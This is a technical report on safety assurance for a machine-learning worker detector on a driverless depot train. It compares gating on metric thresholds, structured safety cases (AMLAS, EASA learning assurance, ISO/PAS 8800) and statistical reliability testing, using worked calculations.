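CESA treats an index value below 0.1 as very stable and one of 0.25 or more as poor. But its formula compares the validation or test data with the training data, so if all three sets contained 3% night images, the index would be zero, a perfect score. CESA also says the data should follow the real distribution of the task, but it gives no number for that rule. The depot team catches the fault only because it uses real encounters as the reference.

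### Which work the team repeats

The night images are missing because the data plan set no minimum, so the design stage reopens. A camera crew could fill this gap in a few nights, but the plan may have left others, such as missing images of crouching workers or rain. The new plan sets a minimum for every condition and for important combinations, including crouching at night. The requirements stay closed because they already covered night work. If they had left it out, the project would have had to return to the first gate.

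The volunteers stage another 4,900 encounters at night, which adds 24,500 images and brings the total to 74,500. Of these, 26,000 (35%) show the depot in the dark. The stability index falls to 0.01.

Some earlier results no longer apply:

| Work | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and target | No | The hazard and the conditions have not changed |
| Choice of network | Yes | The team compared the candidates mostly on daytime images |
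| Time per image | Only with a new network | More training data do not change the amount of computation |
| Label audit | Yes, on the new images | People are harder to outline in the dark |
| Code review | Only for changed code | The old findings still apply |
| Training and alarm level | Yes | New data change the weights and the scores |
| All tests of the trained model | Yes, by day and by night | A model that improves at night may get worse by day |

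Training the model to perform better at night adjusts the same weights it uses for daytime images, so any earlier result may change. Daytime performance therefore needs to be tested again, even though the complaint was about the night.

In this case the same network comes out best, and the project passes the reopened design gate. Because the assessors stopped at the data check, nobody has yet used the 5,000 test encounters.

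### Implementation: the second attempt

The new model first has to cope with disturbed images. CESA subtracts the accuracy on disturbed data from the accuracy on clean data, and suggests adding random noise to 20% of the validation examples. If the assessor then calculates accuracy over the whole set, a drop of ten percentage points on the noisy images appears as a drop of only two, because the other 80% of the images are clean. The depot team therefore disturbs every image in a separate copy of the set and finds a drop of 1.5 points, within its limit of two.

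Adversarial images are a harder test. To make them, engineers calculate whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shift every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. This finds damaging small disturbances that random noise rarely produces, so the test is worth running even though SMIRK's assessment left out deliberate attacks and few people would want to sabotage a depot train this way. The detector must find at least 95% of the people in the altered images, and it finds 96.8%.

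The model also has to work on the train's own equipment. Pitchai Muthu M (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, cites experiments by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images received different classifications on different mobile devices, partly because of image compression and the camera's own processing. Pitchai Muthu M works for Advantech, which makes industrial computers, so he has an interest in drawing attention to hardware, but the measurements come from other researchers. He proposes separate gates for the equipment. For example, engineers would confirm that the camera and other connections work before installing the model. They would also check that the model runs on the intended processor, because software can switch to a slower one without warning.

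The depot team runs the model on the raw recordings of all 5,000 test encounters, using both an office workstation and the train's computer, which stores the weights with less precision. The model misses two people on the workstation and three on the train's computer, and the result from the train's computer is used for the gate.

It also counts whole encounters, whereas SMIRK's main limits applied to single images. Borg and colleagues allowed SMIRK to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in 7% of images. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million. But consecutive images are almost identical, so a detector that misses a worker once is likely to keep missing them.

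Borg and colleagues had a further requirement for this problem: in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian more than once. This allows failures in 1% of sequences, but the results table allows 3%. The complete detector, with its check for unusual images, failed in 2.3% of sequences on the independent verification data, so it met the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. Because a threshold can shift in this way, the assessor at the depot copies each threshold from the approved documents and rejects any later change that has no recorded reason.

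That check for unusual images also made SMIRK miss more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues added it because SMIRK mistook too many cones and other simple shapes for pedestrians. On the verification data, it cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The overall miss rate of 3.2% was still below the limit of 7%. However, misses of the only adult man in the data, a construction worker, rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the only woman rose from 74 to 87. His clothing probably looked too different from the training images. Depot workers wear similar clothing, so the same fault could go unnoticed if only an overall figure were checked.

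The depot team therefore also reports results for each group. Two of the three misses happened in the 2,000 night encounters and one in the 3,000 daytime encounters. As with SMIRK, engineers from a company that did not build the model run the final test.

| Index | How the team measures it | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | Second check of 2,000 images, including new ones | 0.5% or less | 0.4% |
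| Balance of day and night | Stability index against real encounters | Below 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Effect of noise | Drop in people found on disturbed images | 2 points or less | 1.5 points |
| Adversarial images | Share of people found | 95% or more | 96.8% |
| Effect of hardware | Encounters with a different result on the train's computer | 5 or fewer in 5,000 | 1 |
| Miss rate in the worst group | Test encounters, by group | 0.2% or less | 0.1%, at night |
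| Overall miss rate | 5,000 test encounters on the train's computer | 0.1% or less | 0.06%, or 3 misses |

Every result meets its threshold and the project passes. Before anyone relies on a model to stop a train, the gate can show whether it performs worse on the train's computer than in the office.

But the gate allows an overall miss rate of 0.1%, ten times the required limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters (0.01%). With 20,000 encounters a year, a detector that barely passed would miss 20 people a year, compared with the two assumed in the hazard analysis. At the measured rate of 0.06%, the detector would miss 12 a year, but that rate is imprecise because it is based on only three misses. None of the project's documents explains the difference between the threshold and the requirement, and the assessor has no rule for comparing the two.

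### Operation: the detector on the train

The last gate takes in the approved model, the installation records, a trial plan and the rules for withdrawing the detector from service.

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how safe.trAIn planned such evidence for a driverless regional train. The methods included a dedicated test track and shadow mode, in which the detector runs during normal service but cannot control the train. The depot team uses both. Four weeks in shadow mode with a driver on board produce only about 1,500 encounters, too few to check the miss rate again, so the team uses them mainly to count false alarms. It runs the dangerous tests on a closed track with dummies.

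Response time matters because the system can detect someone and the train can still fail to stop in time. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 of its main pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. The depot engineers measure the time from a dummy's appearance to the brake command. It is 0.7 seconds when the computer is cool and 0.9 seconds after six hours in a hot cabinet. The processor slows down to avoid overheating, so a short test on a cold morning would have missed the increase.

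The engineers simulate rain, glare and dirt by spraying water on the lens, pointing a floodlight at it and smearing it with brake dust. They cannot test every combination of weather, light, distance and posture. Borg and colleagues had 2,430 combinations and reduced them to 25 scenarios in which every pair of values occurs at least once. A similar plan for the depot would include a crouching person at night and a crouching person in the rain, but might not include anyone crouching in the rain at night, so the team adds three-way combinations for the night shift.

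The detector also needs a response to images unlike those in its training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it has learned to rebuild only familiar images, a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. In SMIRK, an unfamiliar image prevents emergency braking, which leaves the decision to the driver. The depot train has no driver, so an unfamiliar image makes it stop. The check has to run early because the train is too close to be sure of stopping within 10 metres, and Borg and colleagues found the check very unreliable at that range and switched it off.

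CESA's methods for equipment faults include disabling a sensor, restricting memory and slowing the processor. The measure is the share of tests without a serious failure. For the depot, the train has to stop safely every time.

| Index | How the team measures it | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slowest of 1,000 trials, including a hot computer | 1 second or less | 0.9 seconds |
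| Rain, glare and dirt | 180 approaches to a dummy | Train stops short every time | 180 of 180 |
| Unusual objects | 100 staged scenes | Train stops in at least 98 | 99 |
| Equipment faults | 40 deliberate faults | Train stops safely every time | 40 of 40 |
| False alarms | Four weeks in shadow mode | At most 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 14 hours |

The result for unusual objects is the weakest of the five because the staged scenes contain only objects that someone thought to include. Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not show it had dealt with unreliability in rare cases, because it lacked sufficient methods for finding those cases and for detecting unfamiliar scenes during operation.

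The project passes and the driver leaves the cab, subject to the withdrawal rules. A driver returns if the detector misses anyone, if false alarms exceed the limit for a week, or if the response time rises above one second. The train also stops operating in any condition outside the approved list, such as snow. Even a detector that exactly met the original target would miss two people a year, so a driver would return about twice a year. At the miss rate measured in the implementation test, a driver would return about once a month.

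The first rule works only if somebody notices the miss. A worker who steps aside may never report the miss, and the detector's log has no entry for a person it did not detect. The operator therefore installs a separate radar and compares its records with the detector's every day.

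## The case for passing a stage on a structured safety argument

The depot train passed all four gates even though its final test allowed ten times as many misses as its requirement. The measurements were sound, but nobody had to explain why a miss rate of 0.1% was good enough for a target of 0.01%. Advocates of safety cases see this as a general fault of gating on indices. They say a list of passed indices is evidence without an argument, and each stage should end in a reasoned claim that can be traced to a hazard.

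Engineers can't measure risk on the model itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains that they have to translate safety into measures of performance and robustness, and that a lot can go wrong in the translation. If engineers only count errors, a model that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph scores the same as one that reads it as 70 mph, though the second error is far more dangerous. A table of indices shows the result of the translation but not the reasons for it.

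The reasons also depend on where the model runs. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, note that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. If the operator moved the depot detector to a train that passes crowded platforms, a misses-per-encounter index could stay the same even though a hundred times as many people were at risk.

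A competent team derives its index thresholds from the hazard analysis, as supporters of indices can point out. That derivation is an argument, and a team that writes it down has started a safety case. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the team must write down its reasoning, so that others can challenge it, before the project moves to the next stage.

### Claim, argument and evidence

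A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector works at night". Evidence is what the team has measured or checked, such as two misses in 2,000 night encounters. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the result should hold on later nights because the encounters come from the same depot and cameras and cover three months of ordinary shifts, and the team did not use them in training.

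Once the reasoning is written out, a reviewer can raise objections that would not be possible from the 0.1% figure alone. For example, if the three months were April to June, the reviewer can point out that the recordings contain no winter fog.

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts the main claim at the top of a diagram, the smaller claims that together support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions and justifications have their own symbols, and a diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

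Other fields used structured safety arguments, known as safety cases, before they were applied to machine learning. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every North Sea operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Britain's armed forces later adopted safety cases for their aircraft.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine learning component (a trained model and the computer it runs on). It has six stages, and at the end of each the team fills in an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims. The team works through the stages alongside development and may have to return to an earlier one if it finds a problem.

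Much of the groundwork comes from the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AMLAS. The survey covers more than two decades of research, and Ashmore and colleagues knew of no earlier survey that dealt with assurance across the whole lifecycle. It lists the properties that the products of each stage should have. For example, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and a deployed model should be fit for purpose, tolerated and adaptable. "Tolerated" means that the rest of the system can cope with an occasional wrong output, because models rarely reach the reliability of conventional components. The survey describes good evidence, and AMLAS adds the claims that the evidence has to support.

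**Scoping** comes before anyone chooses a network. The team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position. The requirement doesn't specify a metric, so it still applies if the technology changes. The team must argue that the component meets such requirements in the environment the team has described. It can set less demanding requirements if a second sensor or a human supervisor provides protection, but it must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

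**Requirements** turn these statements into something engineers can test. In the crossing example, they are a position error of at most five pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting people, whatever their pose. The team has to argue that the numbers preserve the original intent. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that exactly meets them and check the results. Such a simulation would have shown that the depot's threshold allowed 20 misses a year instead of two. Hawkins and colleagues offer 0.93 as an illustration, without deriving it from a hazard as a real project would have to.

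For data, the team argues separately that its data requirements are good enough and that the data meet them. The depot's design gate checked only that some data matched each requirement, so a plan with no minimum number of night images passed. Under AMLAS, the team would have had to justify the plan in writing. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

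Gaps in the data are acceptable if the team identifies them and argues that they don't matter. A road-sign classifier that covers 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to handle, and few projects will have images of them all. The team also keeps a separate set of verification data that the developers never see. The people who assemble it look for realistic cases that will break the model.

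The **learning** stage requires an argument that the type of model, its settings and the training process suit the requirements. The developers keep a log of their main decisions and the reasons for them. Suppose training produces five models, all above the minimum accuracy for every class of object, but each best at a different class. An index gate would pass all five. The best choice depends on which mistakes are most dangerous, and Hawkins and colleagues add that it may differ between town and countryside.

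Verification has to be independent of development, and every safety requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof. The team must argue that the tests cover enough of the operating environment and that the test equipment resembles the real system. The results also have to be meaningful to a safety engineer. A proof that the output for one image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06 is mathematically sound, but it gives little evidence of how the network performs in rain. If a network that predicts stopping distances is safe at every tested value except three, its percentage score may look excellent, but the team still has to collect more data around those three points to find out how far the unsafe region extends.

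At deployment, the argument shifts from the model to the system around it. The team predicts how the model will go wrong, logs these predictions, and argues that the system will detect the errors and respond safely. The system must also check that the assumptions made during development still hold. For example, if engineers developed a pedestrian detector for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets dark.

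Hawkins and colleagues suggest compensating for a detector with 80% accuracy by taking the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive images tend to share their errors, so a good reviewer would ask for evidence that the errors are independent before accepting the claim.

AMLAS states its limits openly. It is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. It covers only the machine learning component and assumes that the safety requirements handed down from the system are correct, so the whole system needs a safety case as well. The first version was also published before the case studies planned to validate it were carried out.

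SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system whose tests served as a model for the depot's, was one of the early applications of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues published its complete safety case. Writing out the argument did not prevent the mismatch between a requirement and the looser limit in the results table, but it did allow an outsider to find it.

### One claim about the depot train

One example is the claim that the train will hit someone at most once in 100 years, the figure the operator accepted in the hazard analysis. This claim holds only if four smaller claims are true.

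| Claim | Evidence from the four gates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People come near the moving train at most 20,000 times a year | 5,000 encounters in three months of recordings | Busier seasons |
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | 3 misses in 5,000 encounters | A reason to accept six times the target rate |
| The train stops in time for everyone it detects | 180 successful approaches to a dummy | Tests on wet rails |
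| After a miss, the person steps aside 199 times in 200 | None | Any measurement at all |

No index covers the claim in the last row. The check at the requirements gate confirmed that both hazards had numerical targets, but nobody had to examine what the targets assumed. A diagram of the argument would mark this claim with a diamond to show that it is unsupported.

The argument also exposes a problem with the arithmetic. The team multiplied the miss rate by the share of people who fail to step aside, which is valid only if the people the detector misses are as likely to step aside as other workers. Those people are likely to be crouching beside the wheels, and many will be using noisy tools and wearing ear protection, so they are less likely to hear the bell.

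The operator could test the bell on workers wearing ear protection, or ban trains from moving while anyone is working beside the wheels. It could also connect the radar, so far used only to check the detector's records, to the brakes. The operator would then have to argue that the radar and the camera do not miss the same people.

Once reviewers have found the gap in the safety argument, the team can define an index to measure it, such as the share of workers wearing ear protection who react to the bell. The argument thus helps the team decide what to measure, but only if reviewers notice the gap. An engineer could write "workers will hear the bell" and a tired reviewer could accept it.

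### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA requires similar justification through a more fixed process, which it calls learning assurance. An applicant must show, with planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training. The trained model must then meet its requirements and still meet them on new and disturbed inputs.

Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from the requirements for the aircraft to individual pieces of code, then back up through tests at each level. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a W-shaped process for neural networks, with an extra descent and ascent in the middle. They developed the idea further in a second report.

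The applicant starts with the requirements and a description of the system's operating conditions. It then specifies and collects the data, plans the training and trains the model, which is the first low point of the W. After verifying the trained model, the applicant converts it into the version that will run on the aircraft, the second low point, and verifies that version on the real hardware. Finally, people who did not do the original work check the data and the learning process again, and the applicant shows that the system meets its original requirements.

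Each step has objectives, such as showing that the data are complete and representative and keeping training and test data apart. The applicant must also show that training is stable, meaning that a small change in the data does not produce a very different model. Another objective is to give a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model can perform on new inputs than on the data already used. These bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks, so meeting this objective may be harder than passing any accuracy threshold.

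Learning assurance falls between an index gate and a safety case. Its objectives are the same for every applicant, which makes projects easier to compare, but an applicant can't meet most of them with a number alone. EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that AI assurance, explainability, human oversight and ethics work best together "rather than as separate checklists". It suggested that the authorities ask applicants how the evidence connects to the safety assessment and what the system should not be used for.

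None of this is binding yet. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper as guidance in March 2024. It released a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention.

The formal rulemaking is further behind. The November 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it would not cover an aircraft equivalent of the driverless depot train. Comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, gave 2026 as its planned date.

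The joint industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 is also unfinished. Its committee first assessed, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), whether existing aviation standards were compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE (2025), the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, opened the draft for public comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026.

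EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and its *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also lists supporting information and worked use cases for mid-2027. Companies that want to certify a learned component before the standard is finished have to agree on the evidence with the regulator case by case.

### Road vehicles and functional safety

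In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full standard, so ISO can issue it faster. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are dangerous even when nothing has broken.

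Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the safety requirements for an AI system from the hazards of the vehicle and prepare an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also carry out a safety analysis of the data to find out how faults in it could lead to dangerous behaviour. This analysis would identify which label errors could cause the system to miss a pedestrian, whereas a 0.5% threshold for label errors counts them all equally. For example, a few missing bounding boxes around crouching people may matter more than hundreds of boxes that are slightly too large.

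ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers functional safety and AI systems. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but it considers whether existing methods can justify using a given technology at all, a question that comes before setting any threshold. The report sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, from AI that makes automatic decisions within that function to AI that engineers have separated from it so completely that it cannot affect safety.

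TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 makes a similar division.

The depot detector decides automatically when to brake, which puts its use in the most demanding category, and a deep network is at best Class II. An index gate has no equivalent of Class III, so it can reject a model for poor results but not because its good results are insufficient evidence. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn these ideas into requirements.

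### The Nimrod Review and other objections

The most serious evidence against safety cases is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the case had missed the key dangers, and that a careful one would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

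He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% unclassified. A crude index would have done better, because a gate that required every hazard to be closed would have stopped the project.

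Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. The risk of overlooking such evidence is considerable for the depot train, because its operator has bought the equipment and told the drivers that they will be leaving.

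Critics also object that nobody can say when an argument is sufficient. Many of the claims in AMLAS, including the main claim about data, use the word "sufficient" without giving a number. Two honest assessors can disagree about the same case, whereas they would agree that a miss rate of 0.06% is below a threshold of 0.1%. But that agreement was of little use at the depot, because the threshold was wrong. A safety case can also contain thresholds, and the assessors' disagreement is then about the reasons for them, which are the uncertain part.

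The amount of work is a more practical problem. Borg and colleagues count 34 pieces of safety evidence that AMLAS produces for a single component. Engineers have to update some of these whenever they retrain the model, and Ashmore and colleagues mention applications with weekly or even nightly updates. The usual answer is to scale the work to the risk. For example, EASA proposes that a software tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently check its output. The work of a full safety case is easier to justify for a depot train that could kill someone than for a model that sorts maintenance reports.

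One way advocates of safety cases answer the charge of bias is to call for independent challenge. Hawkins and colleagues want the separation between developers and verifiers to grow with the criticality of the model, up to using different teams or organisations. However, the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for approving the work without checking it properly. An independent reviewer needs enough time, access to the raw data and the power to stop the project.

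The other reply is to record the counter-arguments. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes writing doubts, called defeaters, into the safety case next to the claims they threaten. "Workers with ear protection won't hear the bell" would then stay in the depot's case until someone refuted it, changed the design or accepted the risk by name. The gate could stay closed while any defeater was unanswered. A team that thinks of few objections would pass easily under that rule, so people outside the team have to write some of them.

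Reviewing a safety argument, however thoroughly, does not replace missing measurements. Reviewers can establish that three misses in 5,000 encounters do not support a claim of one miss in 10,000, but the operator still needs other evidence, such as more trials or a reliability model, to find out whether the claim is true.

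## The case for relying on statistical testing under operating conditions

Advocates of statistical testing argue that, because reliability is a probability, the only direct evidence about it is a record of the system working or failing under the stated conditions. Clean labels, careful code and a sound argument may make failures rarer, but assessors need a sample of uses from the operational profile to estimate how rare they are.

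Even a useless model can get a perfect score on an index. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" whatever the image. It is perfectly robust, because no disturbance changes its answer, but it gets every other animal wrong. A test on ordinary photographs would quickly reveal these errors.

Functional safety engineers already accept part of this view. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, though its drafters recognise that such tests can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

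### How long a test has to be

If a detector misses a share p of the people it meets, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The depot operator wants to avoid accepting a bad detector that was merely lucky. It therefore chooses a small risk, α, and makes the test long enough that a detector at the limit of what is tolerable would get through it only with probability α:

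(1 − p)ⁿ = α

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the test:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Testers usually set α at 0.05, which they call 95% confidence. For the depot's requirement of at most 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, n is 29,956. When p is small, n is approximately 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

The test can allow for a few misses, but it then has to be longer:

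| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Time at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 1.5 years |
| 1 | About 47,400 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | About 63,000 | 3.1 years |
| 3 | About 77,500 | 3.9 years |

The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. If the operator began with the first row and moved down one each time the detector missed someone, a bad detector would get several chances to pass by luck, and the risk of a false pass would exceed 5%.

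Good detectors can also fail these tests. A detector that misses exactly 1 person in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss, while one ten times better has a 74% chance. To pass, a manufacturer therefore has to aim for a miss rate well below the required one.

### What the depot's test showed

The depot detector missed three people in 5,000 encounters, a rate of 0.06%. The true rate could be higher or lower, since another 5,000 encounters might have produced one miss or six. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which a detector would miss three or fewer people in 5,000 encounters only 5% of the time. Here it is about 0.155%, or 31 missed people a year.

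That is above the 0.1% threshold the detector passed and more than 15 times the required 0.01%. The assessors compared the measured rate with the threshold without accounting for its uncertainty. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 0.1%, they could have accepted at most one miss in 5,000.

The test was also too short to show that the detector meets the requirement. Even with no misses, the upper bound would have been 0.06%, six times the target. The three misses are evidence that the detector fails the requirement, because a detector that missed 1 person in 10,000 would miss three or more in 5,000 encounters only about 1.4% of the time.

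### Targets beyond the reach of testing

For systems that run continuously, engineers state the target as a failure rate per hour, and the required test lasts about 3 divided by that rate. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

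Aviation regulators set targets such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this target is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results come in. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

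t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. By the same formula, a detector that has just passed a test of 30,000 encounters has a 60% chance of getting through the next year's 20,000 encounters at the depot without a miss. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before there was an even chance of another billion.

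An observer who is already confident in a system needs less testing, but that confidence needs a basis. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. This observer essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before the test begins.

NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the average testing time before a first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, that time is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. The equipment is so expensive that few projects can afford to test more than ten copies.

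*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, 2016) raises the same problem for self-driving cars, asking how many miles they would have to cover to demonstrate their reliability. If the target is one death in 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers in the United States, the formula gives 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need six years. If one person died, the total would rise to about 474 million miles. A company can measure the rate of minor crashes much sooner because they are more frequent, but it would then have to show that this rate predicts the rate of deaths.

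### Attempts to shorten the test

Fixing each fault as it appears makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable, because the faults that appear often are found early and the remaining ones rarely appear.

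Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply carry over the old version's record. The same is true of retraining a neural network.

Redundancy looks more promising. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 person in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters. Engineers could then test each sensor separately in a few hundred encounters. But if both tend to miss a worker crouching behind a wheel, the joint miss rate could be close to 1 in 100.

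Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot prove independence without testing the combined system for as long as before. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such a link can be hard to detect when failures are rare. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, even though the system might be 1,000 times less reliable than engineers would calculate by assuming independence.

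A developer's record is limited evidence that its next system will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n past projects, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this leaves an 8% chance of failure, which is high for a system that could kill someone. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

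Testing is far more practical for a system that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated the test of more than a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. The depot detector also benefits, because its target applies to encounters and a computer can run through 30,000 recorded encounters quickly, although recording them is slow.

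Simulation would remove even that delay. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is correct. A million simulated encounters with workers who always stand upright would give a very precise estimate of reliability around upright workers, but not of reliability in operation.

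Where testing cannot support the reliability target, designers can require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so plants also relied on separate protection systems. The reliability required of those systems has since increased. The required probability of failure on demand was 1 in 10 million for the protection system at Sizewell B and 1 in a billion for the proposed UK EPR reactor.

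### A reliability model built from small cells

Combining operational data with robustness tests is another way to get more out of limited data. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* introduced a model that does this, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended it in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. The model takes four steps to estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify its next input.

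The main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points on a square into two classes. The square has sides of length 1, and the closest two points from different classes are 0.004013 apart. The researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) with sides of 0.004, slightly less than that distance, so that all the points in a cell should belong to the same class.

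To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, kernel density estimation replaces every recorded point with a small, smooth hill and adds the hills together. The height of the surface at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability that the next input falls in that cell. This step needs no labels, so the data takes little effort to collect.

The method estimates the model's error rate in each cell as the share of random points in the cell that the model gets wrong. If the cell has labelled points and their labels agree, that label is taken as the correct answer for the whole cell. If the labels disagree, the method assumes that the model is always wrong in that cell. If the cell has no labelled points, the method runs the model on random points inside it and takes the most common answer as correct.

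**Multiplying and adding.** The overall probability of error is the same sum as for the pfd, taken over cells instead of single inputs:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the model's error rate there. The depot's results allow a crude version with just two cells, day and night:

0.6 × 1/3,000 + 0.4 × 2/2,000 = 0.0002 + 0.0004 = 0.06%

If the operator moved more work to the night shift, so that 70% of encounters happened after dark, the estimate would rise to 0.08%. The team can calculate this without another test, although two misses are a weak basis for the night figure.

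Every estimate has some uncertainty, so the method also calculates a variance for each cell and combines them into an upper bound. The first experiments gave these results:

| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Average error over cells | Error weighted by the profile | Upper 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
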